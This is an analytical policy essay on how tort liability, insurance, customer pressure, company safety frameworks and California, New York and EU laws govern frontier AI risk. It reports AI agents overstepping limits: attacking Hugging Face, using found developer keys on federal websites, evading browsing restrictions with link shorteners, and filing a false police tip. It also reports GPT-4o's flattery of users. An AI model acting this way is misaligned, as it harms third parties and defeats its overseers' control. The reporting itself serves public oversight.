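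Few of these disputes are close to being resolved. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge ruled only on whether the case had to wait for a similar one in state court, not on whether OpenAI was at fault. On 1 December the families in San Francisco still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

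Ball predicted that the companies would lose some of these cases, and they may. So far, the lawsuits have shown that families can get an AI company into court and sometimes obtain a settlement, but they have not established how safe a chatbot must be. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any verdict on its design will come too late to change that model, but it could influence later ones.

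### New liability rules in Europe

The European Union has passed legislation that settles some questions American judges are still debating. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore not help the company much in Europe.

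The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health, which matters for chatbot cases. Companies cannot avoid liability through their terms of use, and member states can no longer cap the total that a company pays for a series of identical defects.

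The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A parent in Lyon would therefore not have to explain how a neural network produced a particular sentence. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

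But the directive covers only certain harms to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A business would have to rely on other law if an AI agent wrecked its systems. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. Scientific uncertainty can therefore excuse a developer whose product hurts someone, whereas under the 2025 statement it would stop the developer from going ahead. A developer would still struggle to claim ignorance of a danger that researchers had warned about for years, even if nobody could detect it in a particular model.

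The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people sue for negligence by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 EU countries.

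### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability under US law. The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish information about how it works and where it fails.

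Neither bill has become law. The Lummis bill would give a company protection from liability in exchange for disclosure. That exchange may be reasonable for a diagnostic tool that a trained doctor checks, but it would make less sense for a system that could act on its own, because no professional would be able to catch its mistakes.

### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance companies have a financial reason to estimate accurately how dangerous AI is, and several would rather not cover it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

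Insurers may want these exclusions even if they don't expect a catastrophe. An insurer can cover house fires because most of its customers' houses will not burn down in the same year. But thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model and suffer from the same flaw on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from an AI provider's error.

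Insurance exclusions can make businesses more careful. A hospital that has to pay for its AI's mistakes itself may choose a safer model or wait to adopt one. But an insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to inspect safeguards or offer discounts for good ones. Fire insurers helped make buildings safer because they kept selling cover and set conditions for it.

### Harms larger than the company

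Liability law is weakest against tail risks, the unlikely but very large harms that are the main concern of the Statement on Superintelligence. A company can't pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets.

Suppose an AI system could cause $100 trillion of harm, close to a year of the world's economic output, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. A safeguard that reduces the chance of this harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, which can lose at most $1 trillion. If the safeguard costs $5 billion, *Carroll Towing* rightly requires the company to adopt it, but liability law can't enforce this duty because the company's shareholders would be better off without the safeguard.

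The table shows what the same reduction in risk is worth at different sizes of harm, for a developer with $1 trillion.

| Size of the harm | Value of the safeguard to society | Value to the company | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |

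If courts work well, liability gives a company the right incentive up to the point where the harm would bankrupt it. It takes much less harm to bankrupt a smaller developer. A start-up worth $1 billion would value the same safeguard at only $1 million, even though its model might be just as dangerous.

Executives have reasons besides money to prevent a disaster, since they and their families would live through it too. But each company in a race may think that a rival would cause the disaster anyway, and a chief executive who spends $5 billion on a safeguard has to explain the expense to investors.

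Ball concedes that tail risks are a classic case for public policy beyond liability. He himself raised the example of a $100 trillion pandemic, whose victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still not receive full compensation. When Tegmark asked who would pay if everyone were extinct, Ball agreed that liability "does not help you" then. He also told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems, that it is no answer to say a terrorist would be liable for the pandemic he caused. He said AI companies are responsible for mitigating some harms that people have discussed at length.

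Ball can accept this without supporting Tegmark's regulator. He would rather place controls where a digital plan has to become physical, for example by requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Screening could well stop an amateur with a chatbot from making a virus. It would do much less about an AI system that escaped its developer's control and did its damage through computers. Ball thinks nobody has explained persuasively how AI could cause extinction, so he sees less need to plan for it. Both men accept that lawsuits could not deal with such a harm, so their disagreement is about how likely it is.

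### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one occurred, as well as for the damage it did. Victims would not have to prove malice or recklessness.

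Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $100 trillion harm. The $1 trillion company could not pay for $99 trillion of that, so the expected harm it escapes paying for is $9.9 billion. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the same flaw will cause a $100 million accident first. To make the company take the whole risk into account, a court would have to add punitive damages of:

$9.9 billion ÷ 10% = $99 billion

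A company that expected this would have a strong reason to fix the flaw before releasing the model. Weil's idea also suits Ball's sequence, because courts would apply it after a real accident and nobody would need a licence.

The punitive award in this example would be 990 times the actual damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Ten years earlier, it had upheld one of more than 500 times the actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. Weil's proposal fits the earlier decision better, but a company facing a $99 billion award would appeal.

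The court would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The punitive damages would fall to $990 million if it chose 1 in a million and rise to $9.9 trillion, which the company couldn't pay, if it chose 1 in 100. Twelve jurors with no technical training would hear from experts who disagree at least that much, and would have to resolve Tegmark and Ball's argument about the odds of disaster.

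The proposal depends on a warning accident too. The attack on Hugging Face would be a plausible case, since it harmed an identifiable company and a more capable system might have done far worse. But the courts would have nothing to punish if a superintelligence behaved well until nobody could stop it. Companies would also be tempted to hide small accidents if the penalties were very large. Weil's damages would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to report serious incidents, like the one in Dario Amodei's plan.

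### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could instead require developers to buy insurance, as many countries do with drivers. Weil also supports this. A start-up worth $1 billion that had to carry $100 billion of cover could no longer ignore most of the harm it might do, because its premium would depend on the risk. With $100 billion at stake, the insurer would presumably want to inspect the company's safeguards before setting a price.

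This would largely fix the problem of small developers with dangerous models, but it would do little about the largest harms. For the company worth $1 trillion, another $100 billion of cover would raise the value of the safeguard in the table from $1 billion to $1.1 billion, while its value to society is $100 billion. Nobody could sell enough insurance to close that gap, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have less than about $1 trillion of capital, and they need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

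Insurers might also refuse to sell even $100 billion of cover for a frontier model. The insurance requirement would then amount to a prohibition, and underwriters rather than scientists would decide when to lift it. Some signatories of the 2025 statement might be content with that.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. It capped the liability for an accident at $560 million and had the government provide the other $500 million. Operators today must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a major accident they would all contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The cap let companies build reactors, but it left the public to bear any loss above it. A similar cap for AI would weaken the incentive that compulsory insurance is supposed to create.

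## What customers and industry norms already require

Lawsuits come after an injury, but a customer who thinks an AI model is unsafe can act at once. She can cancel her subscription, refuse to buy, or, if she buys for a large organisation, write safety conditions into the contract. AI companies also follow norms that few customers ask about, such as publishing safety policies and letting outsiders test their models. Dean Ball hopes safety standards will develop from experience, a process that depends on these pressures as well as the courts.

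### What buyers can see

Customers push a company towards safety only if they can see a risk and would be harmed by it themselves. Samsung was in that position in 2023. Its engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company banned staff from using such tools. Other businesses also worried about leaks, and that August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies and promised not to train its models on their data. Such promises are now normal in AI companies' contracts with businesses.

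A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records can test how often the model gets a dose wrong, and has good reason to, because mistakes would harm its own patients. The hospital would struggle to find out whether the model would help someone make a virus, and would gain little from knowing, since that person could use the model whether or not the hospital bought it.

Published ratings could show buyers more. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grading is probably strict, because the institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and one of the graders, Stuart Russell, supports one. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), eWEEK warned business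 readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, so a hospital that chose the top-rated company could still get a model that makes mistakes with doses.

### Users who liked the flattery

In April 2025, users got an unsafe product withdrawn within days. OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The product had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

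But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that users had also helped cause the problem. During one stage of training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more of those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later admitted was "the wrong call".

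A user whose chatbot lavishly praises her business plan can't tell from that conversation alone that it praises bad plans too. The pattern was probably much easier to see once people compared their conversations in public. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception even if user tests look good, which in effect means overruling customers when they prefer the less safe product.

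Users showed the same preference again in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Many protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Zane Shamblin's family blames GPT-4o for his death, and OpenAI kept offering the model until February 2026.

### Switching over ethics, and what governments buy

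Some people leave an AI company because of what its product might do to others. In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal and said its contract ruled out the same uses. The next day, 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps.

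A 295% increase means almost four times as many uninstalls. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday, which would barely reduce OpenAI's revenue. The figure also doesn't show how many of those people stayed away. Still, the episode suggests that an AI company can win customers by refusing a request on ethical grounds, at least when the dispute gets heavy news coverage.

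The Pentagon was a customer too, and it used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions. Governments can also set conditions that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. A July 2025 order from Trump tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to charge vendors the cost of removing any that aren't. The order doesn't require vendors to be able to keep their models under control. A large buyer could add that requirement to a contract without a new law, but its officials would need to know how to test for it.

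### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards the company will apply if it does. For example, a company may promise to tighten security once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The norm owes much to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework by February 2025 setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its own limits, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". This resembles the condition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, except that each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has met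 them.

Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence 16 months later. The institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework.

Frameworks have sometimes made companies more careful. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards that its framework prescribed for that case. Customers would probably not have noticed if Anthropic had skipped them.

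Anthropic's B- was the highest grade for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, ahead of OpenAI's C+. Reviewers complained that some frameworks lack numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. OpenAI's executives, for example, can override the company's own safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A court might treat such frameworks as evidence of reasonable care, but within the company, executives decide how far to follow them.

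### Promises to halt

The most important promise in these documents is to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic made it first, committing in its 2023 policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted those words back to the company in September 2026, but Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, had already dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals continued. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful companies carried on.

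In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce.

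The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

A promise that depends on what rivals do is weaker than it looks. Suppose two companies each say they will keep a safeguard unless the other drops it. If one believes, even mistakenly, that its rival has dropped the safeguard, it may drop its own. The rival can then do the same, and neither company will have broken its promise.

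Since June, the companies have behaved better than the texts would suggest. OpenAI halted development in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second halt came hours after the company disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Some had used developer keys they found to collect data from the Department of Education, although the data turned out to be public. Sanders's office complained on 3 September that the companies were not keeping their promises, but this was too harsh, since OpenAI had already halted development once by then.

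| Company | Promise | Later change or exception | Conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause or delay if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Dropped the unilateral pause in February 2026 | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Halt development of models with critical abilities until it has specified safeguards (2025) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | Halted training in July and September |
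| Meta | Stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk (2025) | Weakened or voided, according to the Future of Life Institute | Acknowledged that its AI had hacked another company, according to Sanders's office |

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It didn't name the safeguards or say who would check them. A halt like this shows that a company is willing to stop, but outsiders can't tell whether it started again for a good reason.

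The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September adds outside audits and board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The text also suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, which is the order of events Ball described.

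### Letting outsiders test

Many companies also let outside groups examine their models. British and American government institutes tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models before release in 2024, although no law required it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Google released a test version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company denied this and kept the model on the market.

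The company being reviewed usually sets the terms. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

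METR got much better terms for a later investigation of incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to records of what Claude had done and to let employees share confidential information with it. The arrangement lasts eight weeks, or longer if both sides agree. It shows how far the norm has moved in a year. But METR got these terms only because Anthropic was willing to offer them, and a company with more to hide could offer worse ones or none.

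### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic was having it practise tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

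Anthropic made the case public on 9 October, and it is a useful test of the norm that companies disclose their own failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites.

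Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Few companies in any industry would publish so much about failures that had done little damage.

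But Anthropic disclosed the tip late. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though the delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic told the police only two days before publishing its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

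Anthropic did not know that anything had happened for the first 72 days of the 81-day delay. A stronger norm of prompt disclosure could have shortened only the last nine days. To shorten the first 72, the company would have had to check sooner what its model was doing on other people's websites.

Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, that was partly luck, because the police department's system marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it. The department did not explain why its system marked the tip as spam. A more convincing tip might have sent officers after an innocent person.

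The norm also favours companies that don't look very hard for problems, since they have less to disclose. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, and Condon reports that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Apart from the incidents that some recent laws cover, the public learns only what companies find and decide to publish, and what outsiders happen to notice.

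### Whether a company would hold back a dangerous model

In the debate Shapira hosted, Ball said he trusted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google not to release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. Max Tegmark replied that the companies may not know what they have built.

There is good evidence for Ball's prediction. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A company that delays a product over this risk would presumably delay one that looked capable of a coup.

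The prediction is less likely to hold for xAI, which Ball also named. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking failed safety tests to release decisions. Russell went further and said that companies now plan to release systems even if they are demonstrably unsafe. He didn't name the companies, and OpenAI's later delay suggests this isn't true of all of them.

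The word "seemed" is the weak point in Ball's argument, and recent events support Tegmark. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems during a test of its hacking skills. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered this only in August, while gathering material for METR. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) and reported three similar incidents in July, but missed the January one because it had overlooked a batch of transcripts.

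Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was thorough by ordinary standards, but Claude was checking the records of closely related models and could miss the same problems they do.

OpenAI also took nearly two weeks to notice the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. Both companies published what they found, and neither was hiding a danger it knew about. But for days or months they didn't know what their systems had done, which is easier to establish than what a system might do in future.

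These incidents also happened before any decision about release. Ball is probably right that the most careful companies would not knowingly sell a model that could overthrow the government. That restraint protects the public only if tests reveal the danger and the model stays under control until they do.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

The Philadelphia police had not bought anything from Anthropic, so they could complain but had no subscription to cancel and no contract under which to demand better safeguards. Customer pressure works badly in such cases because the person who gets hurt is not the one who chose the product.

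Suppose a business can buy an AI agent for $100,000 a year or a safer one for $130,000. For the extra $30,000, the safer agent would prevent an expected $220,000 of damage a year, $20,000 to the business and $200,000 to everyone else. The business would save itself only $20,000, so it would buy the cheaper agent. Even perfect information about the risk would not change its decision, unless it cared about harm to others or expected them to sue.

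Some people deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal, which shows that some buyers care how AI companies behave. But that dispute was easy to follow and already in the news. Few people will compare how well companies prevent their models from being stolen or escaping before they choose an assistant to write their emails.

The problem remains even when the harm would reach customers too. An escaped superintelligence would endanger the users of the company that built it as much as everyone else. A user who switches to a safer rival loses whatever she liked about the old product, but her own risk barely changes because the first company carries on with its other customers. She would be better off if all the users left together.

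## What specific rules already require

A law can bind every large developer at once, which no single customer can do. In the 2025 debate that Shapira hosted, Max Tegmark said the United States had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, and that nothing stopped a company from launching a dangerous system. Since then, California's law on frontier models has taken effect, New York has passed one that starts on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has gained the power to fine developers.

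Tegmark's line is therefore out of date for a company that operates in California or Europe. It still holds at the federal level. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* points out that the federal government doesn't regulate the development of frontier models. The sandwich shop also faces stricter rules. It needs a permit before it opens, and California's food code requires it to keep cooked chicken at 41°F or colder, or at 135°F or hotter, which an inspector can check with a thermometer. None of the AI laws sets a comparable number for how safe a model must be.

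### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which its text defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

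A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

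The law did not apply in its first big test, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, considers this a mistake. The law did not apply because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage on its own counts only at the scale of a catastrophe. If an escaped model did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, that would probably not count. Deceiving the developer to get round the developer's controls can count even if it does no harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

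A company's own wording can also make the law hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the framework required them only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders can't yet judge how well incident reporting works, because the state doesn't have to publish anything about the incidents companies report until January 2027, and then it has to publish only anonymous totals.

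New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first much tougher. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Penalties started at up to $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", in the words of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

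The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and copies most of California's definitions. It also removes the ban on unreasonably risky releases. That ban was about as vague as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, but it was the only provision in either state's law that set a level of safety.

New York did keep some stricter rules. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a large developer from building, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

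The reporting deadlines in both states start only when a company notices an incident, so they would not have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to discover Claude's false murder tip.

New York has had little time to prepare. In September, its oversight office got its first full-time employee, and Governor Hochul said the state might also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Registration has opened.

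Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires AI labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that no other US jurisdiction required this and that the three states' laws seem intentionally coordinated.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model, but the Commission decides what to do.

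Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Developers of these models must test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They write their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and should not go ahead with a model that fails them. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its seriousness, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to ten for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only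 the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the act.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

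| Law | Which developers | Harm | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
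| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Similar, plus registration; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Test with state-of-the-art methods; reduce risks; report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

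For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is about $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. A company that wanted to release a model a week early might well find the Californian penalty worth paying, if it was willing to accept the publicity.

### How these laws avoid needing a consensus

SB 53 and the AI Act both apply whether or not scientists agree about the danger. Crossing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only obliges a company to do some paperwork and testing, so the rule doesn't depend on models becoming dangerous at exactly that point. A misplaced threshold would waste effort or miss some models, but it would not ban a harmless product. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and give preference to ones that outsiders can verify.

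The state laws leave the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, to the developer. SB 53 requires a company to set its own thresholds, publish them and keep to them, but it doesn't limit how likely a catastrophe may be. A company that announced it would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe from each model could comply with SB 53 as long as it described its methods honestly and followed them. The press would criticize it, and its framework might later be evidence against it in a negligence case, but the attorney general could not fine it for choosing 5%.

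The company can also change its framework. It has to publish the revised version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve it. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and nothing in the law forbade that. SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary promise binding only until the company rewrites it. The law does more than require disclosure, since breaking a published promise is itself a violation, but it doesn't set a safety level. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) also concludes that California sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

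The law's defenders say it was never meant to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and gives officials ways to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, and the approach fits his view that standards should develop from experience.

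The rules for checking companies are the weaker half so far. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. Moses says a newer Californian law creates a class of state-approved auditors that companies can choose to hire, and another will make AI auditors register from 2029. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to recommend whether to make independent verification compulsory, place auditors inside companies, require kill switches and widen incident reporting. The state would learn far more if companies had to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack than it will by waiting for an incident that kills fifty people.

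Of the three laws, the AI Act comes closest to requiring a level of safety. Its phrase "state of the art" resembles the reasonable care that judges expect in negligence cases, and it becomes stricter as researchers find better methods, without new legislation. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, so a company's own judgment that its limit is acceptable isn't final.

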